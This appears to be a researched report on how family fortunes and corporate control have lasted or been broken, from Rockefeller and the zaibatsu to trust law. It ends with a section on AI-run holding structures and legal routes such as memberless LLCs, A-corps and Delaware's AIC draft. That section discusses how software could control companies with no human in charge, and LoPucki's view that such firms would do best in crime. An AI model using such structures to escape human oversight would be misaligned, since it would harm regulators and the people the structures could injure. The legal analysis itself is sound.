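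Rockefeller gave away more than $500 million during his life and passed over $450 million to his only son, John D. Rockefeller Jr., leaving an estate of only about $26 million when he died in 1937. The son gave away about as much as his father had. The rest passed through a period of high taxes and then to a growing number of heirs.

Rockefeller's gifts also took control away from his family, and this is where the Rockefellers differ most from the Wallenbergs. The Rockefeller Foundation passed to a largely independent board and diversified its endowment, while the Wallenberg foundation kept its block of votes and remained under family leadership.

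Two shareholder votes show the difference. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr. wanted to remove Robert Stewart, the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana, who was caught up in a bribery scandal. The family had about 15 percent of the shares, but Rockefeller persuaded enough other shareholders to win with about 60 percent of the votes. In 2008 most of John D. Rockefeller Sr.'s adult descendants backed a proposal that ExxonMobil appoint an independent chairman. By then they held only a tiny fraction of its shares, and the proposal failed with 39.5 percent of the votes. The family name could still attract attention and support, but the family could no longer force the company to act.

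### What did break large owners

Many fortunes of Rockefeller's time shrank faster than his. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Thomas Piketty estimates that the share of French wealth owned by the richest 1 percent fell from about 60 percent just before the First World War to about 20 percent by the 1970s. Many of these owners had already diversified before the war. In 1912, rich Parisians owned buildings, shares and bonds, and about a fifth of Parisian wealth was abroad. Diversification protected them against the failure of any one company, but not against the government actions that followed.

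Piketty estimates that wartime destruction accounts for only a quarter to a third of the fall in French and German capital relative to national income. Owners also lost foreign investments, most famously when the Bolsheviks refused to honor the Russian government's bonds. Rents and share prices fell, and rich families spent their capital because their incomes no longer covered their usual spending.

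Inflation caused much of the remaining loss of wealth. French prices rose about a hundredfold between 1913 and 1950, so someone who kept 100 francs in bonds over that period ended up with the purchasing power of about one 1913 franc, plus any interest they had saved. Shareholders could do better, since companies can raise their prices too. Companies that had borrowed gained at their bondholders' expense.

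Taxes fall on both shareholders and bondholders. From 1941 to 1976, the top American estate tax rate was 77 percent. Paying that rate on a whole fortune once every thirty years would have the same effect as losing 4.8 percent of the fortune every year. The table compares this with other losses.

| Cause of loss | Loss per year |
|---|---|
| Firm death, for an owner of 1,000 firms | 0.7% |
| The same, if every removal by an exchange is a total loss | 2.9% |
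| Estate tax at 77 percent, paid in full every 30 years | 4.8% |
| French inflation on bonds, 1913–1950, before interest | 12% |
| Decline of Japan's largest estates, 1936–1949 | 24% |

Many families avoided much of the estate tax through trusts and foundations, so 4.8 percent is near the most it could have cost an owner. Still, this one tax could have cost a diversified owner seven times as much as firm failure.

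Nationalization could remove a firm's owner without closing the firm. In January 1945 the French government took over the carmaker Renault. Its founder, Louis Renault, had died three months earlier while under arrest on charges of collaborating with the Germans, and his heirs received nothing for his shares. The company went on making cars and still does. Britain nationalized its coal mines and railways in the same decade, but it compensated the shareholders, who could invest the money elsewhere.

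The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only violent shocks have ever greatly reduced inequality: wars fought by whole populations, revolutions, state collapse and deadly epidemics. Sweden is hard to reconcile with the part about war, because it stayed out of both world wars, yet the share of wealth held by its richest 1 percent fell from more than half early in the twentieth century to about a fifth by the 1970s. The Swedish economist Daniel Waldenström attributes much of the decline in Western countries to the spread of home ownership and pension savings. A rich family's share can fall because other people gain wealth, even if the family loses nothing. This helps explain the long-run averages, but not how particular families lost nearly everything within ten years, as some did in Japan.

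### The zaibatsu lost their families

Before 1945, a few family-owned business groups, called zaibatsu, dominated Japanese industry. In each group, the family owned a holding company that controlled a bank, a trading house, mines and factories. At the end of the war, the four largest (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda) held about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies. They were so diversified that no single failure could have ruined them.

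The American occupation authorities thought the zaibatsu had supported Japanese militarism and decided to break them up. A new commission took over the holding companies' shares and those of 56 members of ten zaibatsu families. It sold the shares to the public, giving employees the first chance to buy. The families received government bonds that they could not cash for ten years, and inflation destroyed most of the bonds' value in the meantime. A one-time tax took up to 90 percent of the largest private fortunes, and the authorities barred family members from their old positions. According to Scheidel, the real value of the largest 1 percent of estates fell by almost 97 percent between 1936 and 1949.

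The firms did much better than the families. The authorities listed 325 companies for possible breakup under a deconcentration law but split only eleven, as American priorities shifted from reforming Japan to rebuilding it as an ally. They had separately ordered the trading houses of Mitsui and Mitsubishi to dissolve, and each broke into more than a hundred small companies. Most of Mitsubishi's pieces reunited in 1954, and most of Mitsui's in 1959. Mitsubishi Bank had to call itself Chiyoda Bank for five years and then took its old name back.

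The Mitsui, Mitsubishi and Sumitomo groups re-formed in the 1950s and 1960s, and Yasuda's bank became the center of a looser group called Fuyo. This time no family or holding company controlled the groups. Professional managers ran the companies, borrowed from the group's bank and met in regular presidents' clubs. The companies also bought small stakes in one another, which together could block an outsider from taking control. Takeovers became a pressing concern after a speculator bought a large block of shares in a Mitsubishi property company in 1952. In La Porta and colleagues' data from the 1990s, eighteen of Japan's twenty largest firms had no controlling owner.

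Governments dismantled both Standard Oil and the zaibatsu holding companies because their owners had too much power, but the effect on the owners depended on who got the shares. The American court gave shares in the successor companies to Standard Oil's existing shareholders, and the largest of them tripled his fortune. The Japanese commission took the zaibatsu owners' shares away, and they never recovered their position, although many of their companies did.

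The owners must also stay dispossessed. The steelmaker Alfried Krupp, whose company had used slave labor during the war, lost his property in 1948 when an American tribunal convicted him of war crimes. In 1951 the American high commissioner in Germany returned the property. Krupp rebuilt the business, which his family owned until he died in 1967. His son had given up the inheritance the year before, so ownership passed to a foundation.

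### When elites recovered without their wealth

Some families have recovered even from permanent confiscation. Emancipation after the US Civil War freed about four million people. Their former owners lost nearly half of the white South's recorded wealth and, except for some in Washington, DC, received no compensation.

Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, followed the former slaveholders' families by linking records of the same households and their descendants across several US censuses. They compared white Southern households that had been equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in enslaved people. For example, of two households worth $20,000, one might have had $15,000 of it in enslaved people and the other $5,000. Because slaveholders had been richer than their neighbors, comparing equally wealthy households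 helped separate the effect of losing slaves from the other effects of being rich.

By 1870 the households that had owned more slaves were much poorer than the others. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940.

This would be surprising if families mainly passed on wealth. On Clark and Cummins' estimates for England, about half of a difference in family position should remain after two generations. Their theory suggests an explanation, that a sudden loss is like bad luck and doesn't change the family's underlying position. Ager and colleagues found signs that marriage and connections to other elite families helped the sons recover, while inherited business skills seem to have mattered less. The sociologist Daniel Bell had argued in *The Break-Up of Family Capitalism* (1957) that the upper class used to rest on property and on "dynastic" marriages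 that kept the property together. In the South, marriages seem to have helped families recover even after they had lost much of their property.

The census stopped recording wealth after 1870, so the evidence for later recovery comes from indirect measures such as occupation. The study compares slaveholders' grandsons with those of equally rich neighbors. Both groups could have drifted toward the average, so the results do not show that the old planters' fortunes came back. The slaveholders also kept most of their land and, within a few years, regained control of Southern politics.

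The Chinese Communists also took land, redistributing more than two fifths of China's farmland around 1950. Local officials labeled each family by class, and during the Cultural Revolution, from 1966 to 1976, a "landlord" label could keep children out of good schools and jobs. In *Persistence Despite Revolutions* (2020), Alesina, Seror and colleagues combined old local records with modern census and survey data to see whether the families of landlords and rich peasants had still stayed ahead.

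The two revolutions largely erased the old elite's lead among the generation that grew up under them. But the grandchildren of the old elite now earn 16 percent more than people from other families and have had over 11 percent more years of schooling.

Alesina and colleagues conclude that parents passed on skills, knowledge and values, and that networks of relatives also survived. They could study only families that stayed in China and had grandchildren. Many landlords had fled or been killed, and the survivors may have been unusually resourceful or well connected.

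These recoveries are evidence against the idea that confiscation can make a society permanently equal, but they are less relevant to whether ownership lasts. Earning 16 percent more than average is an advantage, but it does not by itself give someone power over a company. In both countries the descendants regained a good position in society, but neither study shows them regaining a large block of capital.

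### A verdict on each kind of power

Firm death limited operating capacity the most. When a firm closes and its team scatters, much of what the team could do together is lost, and even a rich owner may be unable to rebuild it. But mergers are much more common than liquidations and often leave the team in place. The Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading houses re-formed after the authorities split each into more than a hundred parts, probably because the people, customers and habits were still there.

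How much firm failure limited control over firms' decisions depended on who had that control. It strongly limited managers, who seldom got a comparable job afterward, and founders with a single company. The fear of failure also restrained firms that never failed, and competition reduced Standard Oil's dominance of refining well before the court intervened. But a family that controlled a dozen companies through a holding company could lose one and keep the rest. Families that lost control of whole groups mostly did so because governments took their shares or because they sold or gave them away.

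Firm failure did little to limit wealth shares, except among the many people who kept nearly everything in one firm. Schumpeter was probably right that a lot of business families rose and fell with their businesses, but they could avoid this by selling some shares and buying others. A rich Parisian could already do so in 1912, and index funds have since made it cheap for almost anyone. For owners who diversified, taxes, inflation, confiscation, large gifts and division among heirs were all greater threats than bankruptcy.

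## How has the law limited ownership without end?

Taxes and confiscation reduced large fortunes after they had formed, but lawmakers have also tried to prevent permanent owners from forming. English kings first targeted the Church, centuries before anyone could buy shares in a company.

### Land in a dead hand

Medieval English landholders held their land from a lord, who held it from a greater lord or the king, in return for services such as fighting. Lords also profited when a landholder died. An adult heir paid to take over the land. If the heir was a child, the lord kept the land's income until the child grew up, and if there was no heir, the lord took the land back (escheat). A monastery never died and rarely sold land, so a lord whose tenant gave it a field lost these gains for good. Such land was in mortmain, from the French for "dead hand".

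The encyclopedia entry *Mortmain* traces the first English restriction to the 1217 version of Magna Carta. In 1279 Edward I banned all transfers of land into mortmain. His stated reasons, in the translation in Fordham's *Statute of Mortmain, 1279*, were that the kingdom was losing services meant for its defense and that lords were losing their escheats. If a monastery acquired land anyway, the lord directly above had a year to seize it. If he did nothing, the next lord up had six months, and so on up to the king, who would grant the land to someone willing to serve. Enforcement cost the Crown little because whoever acted on an offense kept the land.

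The Crown soon began granting exceptions. A donor could apply for a license, usually for a fee, so the ban came to work more like a tax. Others gave land to laymen who promised to hold it for the Church's benefit, an early form of trust. In 1391 Parliament extended the law to these arrangements and to guilds and towns, which also outlived their members. The licenses may have slowed the Church's growth, but the monasteries still owned a large part of England's farmland in the 1530s, when Henry VIII confiscated it.

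### The rule against perpetuities

A landowner who wanted to keep an estate in his family forever could try to leave it to his son for life, then to his grandson for life, and so on, so that no descendant would ever be free to sell it. From 1682 English judges developed a limit, now known as the rule against perpetuities. Under this rule, a future gift of property is valid only if it is certain from the start to take effect or fail within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made.

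Suppose Tarn's founder dies leaving one son and no grandchildren, and her will gives her fortune to her first grandchild to reach 30. The son might have a daughter next year and die the year after. The daughter would then turn 30 about 29 years after his death, which is too late. Under the traditional rule, that possibility makes the gift void from the beginning, even if the son lives to 90. If the will had set the age at 21, the gift would be valid, because any child of his would reach 21 within 21 years of his death (the law allows a few extra months for a child not yet born).

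A lawyer who wants the longest possible trust can name a dozen healthy babies in it, so that the 21 years begin only when the last of them dies. In practice, this makes the limit about a century. The rule also does not stop each generation from putting the property into a new trust, and companies and charities can own property with no time limit.

### Peter Thellusson's will

The rule against perpetuities limits how long a dead person can decide who will own something. *The Rule Against Accumulation*, by Topham, explains that at first no separate rule limited how long a trust could save up its income, so it could keep saving for as long as that rule allowed. Peter Thellusson, a Swiss merchant and banker who had settled in London, took advantage of this. Part of his wealth came from lending to Caribbean planters and supplying goods to slave traders.

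When Peter Thellusson died in 1797, his family reported a fortune of nearly £1 million, but about £700,000 is more realistic, according to *Slavery Connections of Brodsworth Hall (1600-c.1830)* (Seymour and Haggerty, 2010). He left his three sons £23,000 each, his daughters £12,000 each if they married suitably, and his widow an income of £2,140 a year. Trustees were to invest almost everything else in English land and use the income to buy more. They could hand over the estate only after every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The eldest male descendants of his sons would then share it.

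The children went to court and lost. The plan broke no rule, since it would end when people who were already alive had died. According to the encyclopedia article *Thellusson v Woodford*, one forecast put the final fortune at £14 million. That was about 6 percent of Britain's yearly output in 1800, but it would have been a little over 2 percent by the 1850s, close to the share that Rockefeller's fortune represented in 1913.

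The forecast was good arithmetic. The trust ran for 59 years, and at 5 percent a year £700,000 would have grown to

£700,000 × 1.05^59 = £12.5 million

Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act of 1800, often called the Thellusson Act. Its main limit allowed a trust to save up its income for no more than 21 years after the donor's death. At 5 percent, £700,000 would have grown to about £2 million in that time. The Act came too late to apply to Thellusson's own will.

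The last named descendant died in 1856, and the family spent three more years in court over who should inherit. The House of Lords chose two heirs, Lord Rendlesham and Charles Sabine Augustus Thellusson. Because of heavy expenses, they received little more than Peter Thellusson had left, according to *Thellusson v Woodford*. A rough check supports this. Charles's estates brought in £16,000 to £17,000 a year. If they were worth thirty times their annual income, a common price for land, his half came to about £500,000 and the whole fortune to about £1 million. The British economy had roughly tripled in the meantime, so the fortune had halved relative to it.

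Thellusson's insistence on land explains much of the shortfall. Rents usually paid an owner about 3 percent of the land's price, and at that rate £700,000 would have grown to only £4 million. The trustees also bought farmland at prices pushed up by the wars with France, paying an average of £38 an acre up to 1818. Seymour and Haggerty's figures imply that the trustees paid about £25 an acre between then and 1834, though the later land may have been poorer.

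Lawyers and poor management took much of the rest.

- The trustees had little interest in farming. Thellusson's sons collected the rents for a 5 percent fee, and one of them set rents on a Durham estate far too high, against his surveyors' advice.
- The family valued Thellusson's villa in Kent at £25,000. The trustees sold it for £15,800, partly because nobody could find the title deeds, which his solicitors had all along.
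- A plantation in Grenada, on which the trust had a claim of £83,286 including unpaid interest, sold for £3,000.

English Heritage's *History of Brodsworth Hall* concludes that the lawyers and trustees seemed to benefit most. The family's lawsuits may have helped inspire *Jarndyce v Jarndyce*, the endless case in Dickens's *Bleak House*. *The Bridgewater Case*, a Victorian magazine article, cited Thellusson as an example of how often very large wills fail to do what their makers intended.

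The case is evidence that Parliament was right to worry, because nothing in the law would have stopped Thellusson's trustees from earning 5 percent. It is also evidence that the danger was smaller than it looked. Although nobody could spend the fortune, the people who ran it had no fortune at stake and drew fees and salaries whether it grew or not. A trust with cheap, competent and honest managers might have come much closer to the forecast.

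In his will, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, to lend out at interest for two hundred years, with some of the money going to public works after the first hundred. By 1990 Boston's fund had about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. The two funds began with the same amount and nearly the same instructions, so the difference came mostly from how people managed them.

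### How the United States broke up its pyramids

Trust law did not stop families from using one company to control others. In *The Great Pyramids of America*, Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues (2013) reconstructed who controlled large American companies at six dates between 1926 and 1950. They started with the 200 largest non-financial companies of about 1930 and traced each one's owners and subsidiaries. They defined a business group as at least three listed companies controlled by the same owner.

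In 1932 there were 26 such groups, half of them controlled by a family or tycoon. The largest, built around the Morgan bank, had revenues equal to about 6.5 percent of US output, a bigger share than any American company has today. Most of the collapse came in the 1940s.

| | 1940 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| Business groups | 28 | 18 |
| Companies in groups | nearly 1,000 | 330 |
| Share of US corporate assets | over 40% | about 10% |

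President Franklin Roosevelt's administration attacked the groups most directly through the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. The Act required each electricity or gas group to run a single connected network in one industry, with no more than one layer of holding companies above the operating firms. Court challenges delayed enforcement until 1940. Over the next ten years, the average utility group shrank from four levels to two.

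The Act cannot explain most of the decline, because most groups were not in utilities. Of the 104 listed companies that left groups between 1937 and 1950, 34 were on the regulator's list for restructuring under the Act. Congress repealed it in 2005.

A second measure reached every industry. From 1935 the government taxed dividends that one company paid to another, at first at barely 2 percent and by the early 1940s at about 14 percent. The tax applied each time money moved up a level. If τ is the tax rate and n the number of times a dividend passes between companies, the part lost on the way to the top is

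1 − (1 − τ)^n

In a chain of three companies, the lowest company's profits pass between companies twice, so a 14 percent tax on each transfer takes 26 percent of them before the family pays its own income tax. With ten transfers, the tax takes 78 percent.

After 1942 a parent company could escape the tax if it owned at least 85 percent of the subsidiary, but holding such a large stake made a pyramid much less useful. A family would need $614 million to control a billion-dollar company at the bottom of a three-level chain with 85 percent at each level, against $133 million with 51 percent. Kandel and colleagues found that the average stake used to control a group company rose from 66 percent in 1940 to 75 percent in 1950, and that the surviving groups went from 2.8 levels to 2.2.

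The evidence on the other measures is weaker.

| Measure | How it could have worked | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| Securities laws, 1933–34 | Disclosure made it harder for families to shift profits between companies | Family groups disappeared faster than groups with no controlling owner |
| Investment Company Act, 1940 | A holding company with stakes of 50 percent or less had to act as a passive fund | Regulators used it against none of these groups, but nearly all stakes were above 50 percent by 1950 |
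| Estate tax | Heirs might have to sell control to pay it | Break-ups did not clearly follow owners' deaths |
| Antitrust cases | Courts could order break-ups | Only 4 of 640 cases in the 1940s involved a listed group company |

Kandel and colleagues conclude that the reforms worked in combination, and only because Roosevelt kept winning elections and business leaders gave up hope of repeal. This is plausible but hard to test, because the study covers one country at six points in time. That country went through a depression and a world war in the same years, and railroad groups were also losing business to trucks. The timing suggests that laws of this kind take about a decade to work.

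These laws also left owners much better off than the Japanese reforms did. American families could no longer use a little capital to run many companies, but they generally kept or sold their shares. The Du Pont and Rockefeller groups still existed in 1950.

### Trusts that can last forever

American states have since removed much of the older protection. In 1986 Congress began to tax wealth that skipped a generation through a trust, but it exempted the first $1 million from each donor and set no time limit on the exemption. If state law let a trust last forever, the money in it could stay free of estate tax forever. South Dakota had abolished the rule against perpetuities in 1983. Delaware dropped it for most property in 1995, and many other states followed to attract business for their banks and lawyers. More than half of the states now let trusts last forever or for centuries (up to 1,000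 years in Florida).

The law professors Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in 2005 that about $100 billion had moved to states that had abolished the rule. The money went only to states that also didn't tax the income of trusts set up by outsiders, and abolishing the rule had attracted little money before the 1986 exemption. Most donors therefore seem to have cared more about avoiding tax than about controlling their descendants forever.

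Nobody knows how much dynasty trusts hold today, because trusts don't have to publish accounts. Trust companies in South Dakota alone held about $360 billion by 2021, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, but that figure includes other kinds of trusts.

The exemption has grown to $15 million per person, or $30 million for a couple. Suppose a couple puts $30 million into a dynasty trust that grows by 4 percent a year after inflation, fees, income tax and payments to heirs. After a century it holds about $1.5 billion in today's money. If the family had instead paid the current 40 percent estate tax on everything three times during that century, it would have about $330 million. Founders can shelter more by putting in shares while their company is young and the shares are worth little, since later growth doesn't count toward the limit.

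England and Wales also relaxed their rules but kept an end date. Under the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009, a new trust can last 125 years and save up its income throughout. The Act kept a limit on accumulation only for charities, usually 21 years, because they have no end date. Thellusson's plan would be legal in England today, and his trustees could accumulate income for more than twice as long as they did.

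### Making foundations spend

American law allows a charitable foundation to last forever but requires it to spend some of its money each year. In 1969 Congress worried that rich families were using foundations to avoid tax while keeping control of their companies. The Senate considered closing every foundation after forty years but rejected the idea, and Congress instead set a minimum payout. Since 1976 this has been about 5 percent of a private foundation's investments each year. A foundation that pays out too little owes a tax of 30 percent on the shortfall, and 100 percent if it still doesn't pay out the rest.

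The payout rate makes a large difference in the earlier arithmetic for an owner's share of total wealth. With a 7 percent return, fees of 0.5 percent and total wealth growing by 2.5 percent a year, the share of a foundation that pays out 5 percent a year shrinks by 1 percent a year and halves in 69 years. If the foundation pays out only 0.8 percent, as the Wallenberg foundation did in 2025, its share grows by 3.2 percent a year and doubles in 22 years. The 5 percent rule lets a foundation keep growing in dollars while its share of total wealth slowly falls, and no one has to decide when the foundation has become too big. Some people have proposed minimum spending rules for owners in an automated economy too.

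The payout rule has loopholes. Reasonable running costs, including salaries for family members who work at the foundation, count toward the 5 percent. Gifts to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts with no minimum payout of their own, can also count.

Under a second rule from 1969, a foundation and its insiders together may hold no more than 20 percent of the votes in a business, with some exceptions. The Wallenberg foundation's 43 percent of the votes in Investor would break that rule.

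### Do these trusts work, and should the law allow them?

There is little evidence on whether dynasty trusts preserve wealth. Most are less than forty years old, so few have outlived the children of the people who set them up. Those years were also unusually good for American shares. The old trusts that people remember, such as Thellusson's, led to lawsuits or newspaper coverage, whereas a trust that paid ten grandchildren for eighty years without dispute would leave little public record.

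Trusts remove some of the dangers that shrink family fortunes. An heir cannot sell the capital, and creditors or a divorced spouse usually cannot reach it. They also add dangers, because a trustee has less reason than an owner to look for good investments and may take a fee for centuries.

People who would permit long trusts argue that the old objections were about land. A field that nobody could sell might stay in the hands of a bad farmer for generations, whereas a modern trustee can sell any share and buy a better one. Parents may also have good reasons to protect a disabled or reckless child, though that protection is needed for decades rather than centuries. A trust that saves its income also consumes nothing. Its money pays for factories and houses that other people use, and its owners get no benefit until they spend it.

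That last argument is a strong response to the concern that rich families consume too much, but not to concerns about power, because a trust that never spends has more votes every year. The heirs don't necessarily hold that power. If each descendant has two children, the tenth generation has 1,024 members, each with a tiny interest in the trust and little reason to check what the trustee does with its shares.

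## What would an AI-run holding structure be, and which parts exist?

A holding structure is a set of companies, trusts or funds whose main business is owning other entities, as the Wallenberg family's Investor AB does. It is AI-run if AI systems decide what it buys and sells, how it votes its shares and how much it pays out. A trustee with many beneficiaries who rarely check on it could hand all of these decisions to AI systems. No complete AI-run holding structure is well documented, but several of the parts exist.

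The AI can have one of three roles. As an adviser, it makes suggestions that a human owner accepts or rejects. As a manager, it trades and votes by itself for human beneficiaries, but people set its limits and can replace it. As a controller, it runs an entity with no human effectively in charge. As of December 2026, AI advisers are routine at large investors, and AI managers handle some real money, mostly in trading. AI controllers still exist largely in legal theory and draft laws.

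### Advisers and managers

In 2025 BlackRock described a system called Asimov, whose AI agents read research notes and company filings overnight for the firm's stock pickers. The manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund uses Anthropic's Claude to screen companies for problems such as corruption and forced labor soon after it buys their shares. In both cases, people decide what to do with the results.

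AI has also begun to advise on shareholder votes. Many large investors rely on proxy advisers, firms that study the proposals at company meetings and recommend how to vote. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan's asset manager, which looks after more than $7 trillion, was dropping outside proxy advisers for its US votes. Instead, an in-house AI system called Proxy IQ would analyze data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and give recommendations to the portfolio managers, who would still make the final decision.

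How much that decision matters depends on how the managers use it. BlackRock votes on about thirteen proposals per company. If JPMorgan's meetings are similar, its managers face about 39,000 decisions a year, and spending ten minutes on each would take 6,500 hours, or a year's work for three or four people. JPMorgan can easily afford that. But if the managers approve nearly everything without reading it, the system is in effect the manager. To judge whether it is, we would need to know how often they overrule it.

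Some investors stopped deciding for themselves how to vote before AI could help. The law professor Paul Rose counted 114 institutions that followed a proxy adviser's recommendations almost without exception in 2020, though people at the advisers still made the judgments.

AI has gone further in trading. In 2024 the hedge fund firm Bridgewater started a fund with about $2 billion in which machine learning makes most of the decisions under staff supervision. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each and let them trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human approval for about two weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 percent, and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60 percent. These results are weak evidence of skill, because the bets were risky and the contest was short, and models have improved greatly since. The contest was possible under existing law because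 the money belonged to a company whose people could stop the trading.

AI can also run an ordinary business. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment, an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires staff, according to Quinn (2026), *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Andon Market doesn't own other firms, but a holding company would in some ways be easier for an AI to run, since most of the work is reading, trading and voting, which it can do online.

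### A company with no members

The law doesn't treat an AI as a person, so an AI cannot own shares in its own name. It might still control a company that owns them. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this through a limited liability company (LLC), an American business form whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules.

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
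2. She adopts an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers money to the LLC and resigns.

The company now has property and rules but no members. State laws usually dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. Another version uses two LLCs, each the only member of the other, so neither is ever without a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes so generously.

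The law professor Lynn LoPucki accepted in 2018 that Bayern's method would work, and found this alarming. LoPucki argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, and that such companies would do best in crime, where it helps to have no human controller. States would struggle to stop them, because a company can move its registration somewhere more lenient. American states also mostly don't know who controls the companies they register. A new duty to report beneficial owners would have given the federal government some of this information, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

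It is therefore hard to be sure that no memberless company exists. A large one seems unlikely, since American banks generally ask new business customers to name a person who controls the business. Truth Terminal, a chatbot, may be the nearest thing to an AI with its own fortune. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin in 2024, and admirers later sent it cryptocurrency worth far more. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, has kept control of the wallet.

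### The A-corp

Other proposals keep a human owner. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that because AI agents can copy themselves, split up and vanish, it may be hard to tell which one caused a harm or which human should answer for it. They propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that AIs run but identifiable humans must own. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and the AI's acts would count as the A-corp's only when it used the certificate. The manager could pass limited permissions on to other AIs. Anyone harmed could then trace the act to the A-corp and its owners.

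Arbel and colleagues also want the law to influence the AIs directly. An AI needs money and computing power whatever its goals. If the A-corp holds these, a fine hinders the AI's goals, so a competent AI will avoid incurring one. AI managers would also have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would waste their resources, lose to competitors and die, and the survivors would behave like consistent agents.

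This last step relies on firm death, which would discipline an AI-run owner much less than an AI-run shop. A badly organized A-corp with one business might fail within a few years. If the same AIs held small stakes in a thousand companies, firm death would cost them only about 0.7 percent a year. They could still ruin themselves through reckless trading or theft, but not just by running a business badly. A fine that would close the shop could also be a minor expense for the owner.

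### Delaware's draft

Delaware may turn a similar idea into law. Nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500, so other states would notice. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, chief executive of Norm Ai, presented the plan in July 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the program and Nay founded the firm that is building it. In 2023, Nay co-wrote a paper arguing that nothing in several states' existing laws clearly stops an AI from running a company.

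The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AI agent manages the AIC, which has exactly one member. The member may be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The member supplies the capital, and must add more if the AIC runs short, but can read every record and close the company at any time. The member has limited liability, but loses that protection if it uses the AIC for fraud, or if it lets the AIC do business outside its stated purpose when the member knew or should have known. The member may also lose the protection if the AIC has too little capital.

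At first AICs would exist only in a supervised trial. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. Applicants would have to swear that they can switch off the AI agent. The official in charge could order an AIC to dissolve at once if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a crime, harm to the public, or business outside its purpose.

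The draft bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC. But an AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, and the draft doesn't stop it from owning ordinary companies. On a literal reading, an AIC could easily get around the bar by owning an ordinary LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The trial's supervisors could refuse to approve this, but a permanent law that didn't require their approval would need a better rule.

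Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay argue in Fortune (2026) that giving an AI agent its own company makes the agent's conduct visible and traceable. That conduct would be visible mainly to regulators, because the draft bill exempts many of the records from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of November 19, 2026. It would need a three-fifths majority in each house of the legislature.

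### Argentina's "non-human corporation"

In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's 1972 company law. Milei has promoted a "non-human corporation" with optional human shareholders, although it must disclose its ultimate beneficial owners, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026).

The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) still requires every ordinary company to have at least one "person" as a shareholder, though this can be another company. A company that does its ordinary work through AI, without employees, counts as automated and must put "Automatizada" in its name. It pays for any damage its AI causes out of its own assets.

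An automated company can own other companies, and a company with a single shareholder can be the single shareholder of another company. Unless a company offers its shares to the public, its founders must state how long it will last, but they can arrange for the term to renew automatically. A court can dissolve a company whose main activity is criminal. Any assets left after its debts are paid go to public education, except that shareholders who prove their good faith can keep their part.

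The bill also creates a company modeled on the DAO, or decentralized autonomous organization, whose rules run as software on a blockchain. This type of company can operate without shareholders, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), but it needs a human legal representative for anything that requires a person's signature and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Where money-laundering rules apply, it also needs a human compliance officer.

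Milei compared the plan to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that this company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. His main objection is that removing the accountable human creates the kind of liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei answers that regulators can deal more easily with a named company than with hidden software. That argument works for software that would be trading anyway, but it is much weaker for a business that would otherwise have had a human director to prosecute. Other critics say that the threat of prosecution means little to an algorithm. The argument that AIs need resources partly answers them, but only if the fines are large compared with what the company owns.

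The bill stalled after a June hearing that covered liability, state oversight, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). A Senate committee took it up again in August and heard specialists who disagreed about it (La Prensa, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*, 2026). A rival bill in the lower house would also allow automated companies but puts more emphasis on human responsibility and on identifying the real owners (Cámara de Diputados de la Nación Argentina, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*).

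### The routes compared

| | Who may own it | May it own companies? | Human behind it | How it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memberless LLC | Nobody | Yes | None, once the founder resigns | Court order, or the state's time limit if that applies | Legal theory |
| A-corp | Identifiable humans | Presumably, since it can hold property | Its owners | Runs out of money and computing power | Academic proposal |
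| Delaware AIC | One individual or Delaware entity | Yes, except another AIC | A named representative of the member | Member's choice, loss of the member, order of a court or regulator | Draft, not introduced |
| Argentine automated company | One or more people or companies | Yes | Any director who sets up or supervises the AI | End of its term, or dissolution for crime | Bill in Senate committee |

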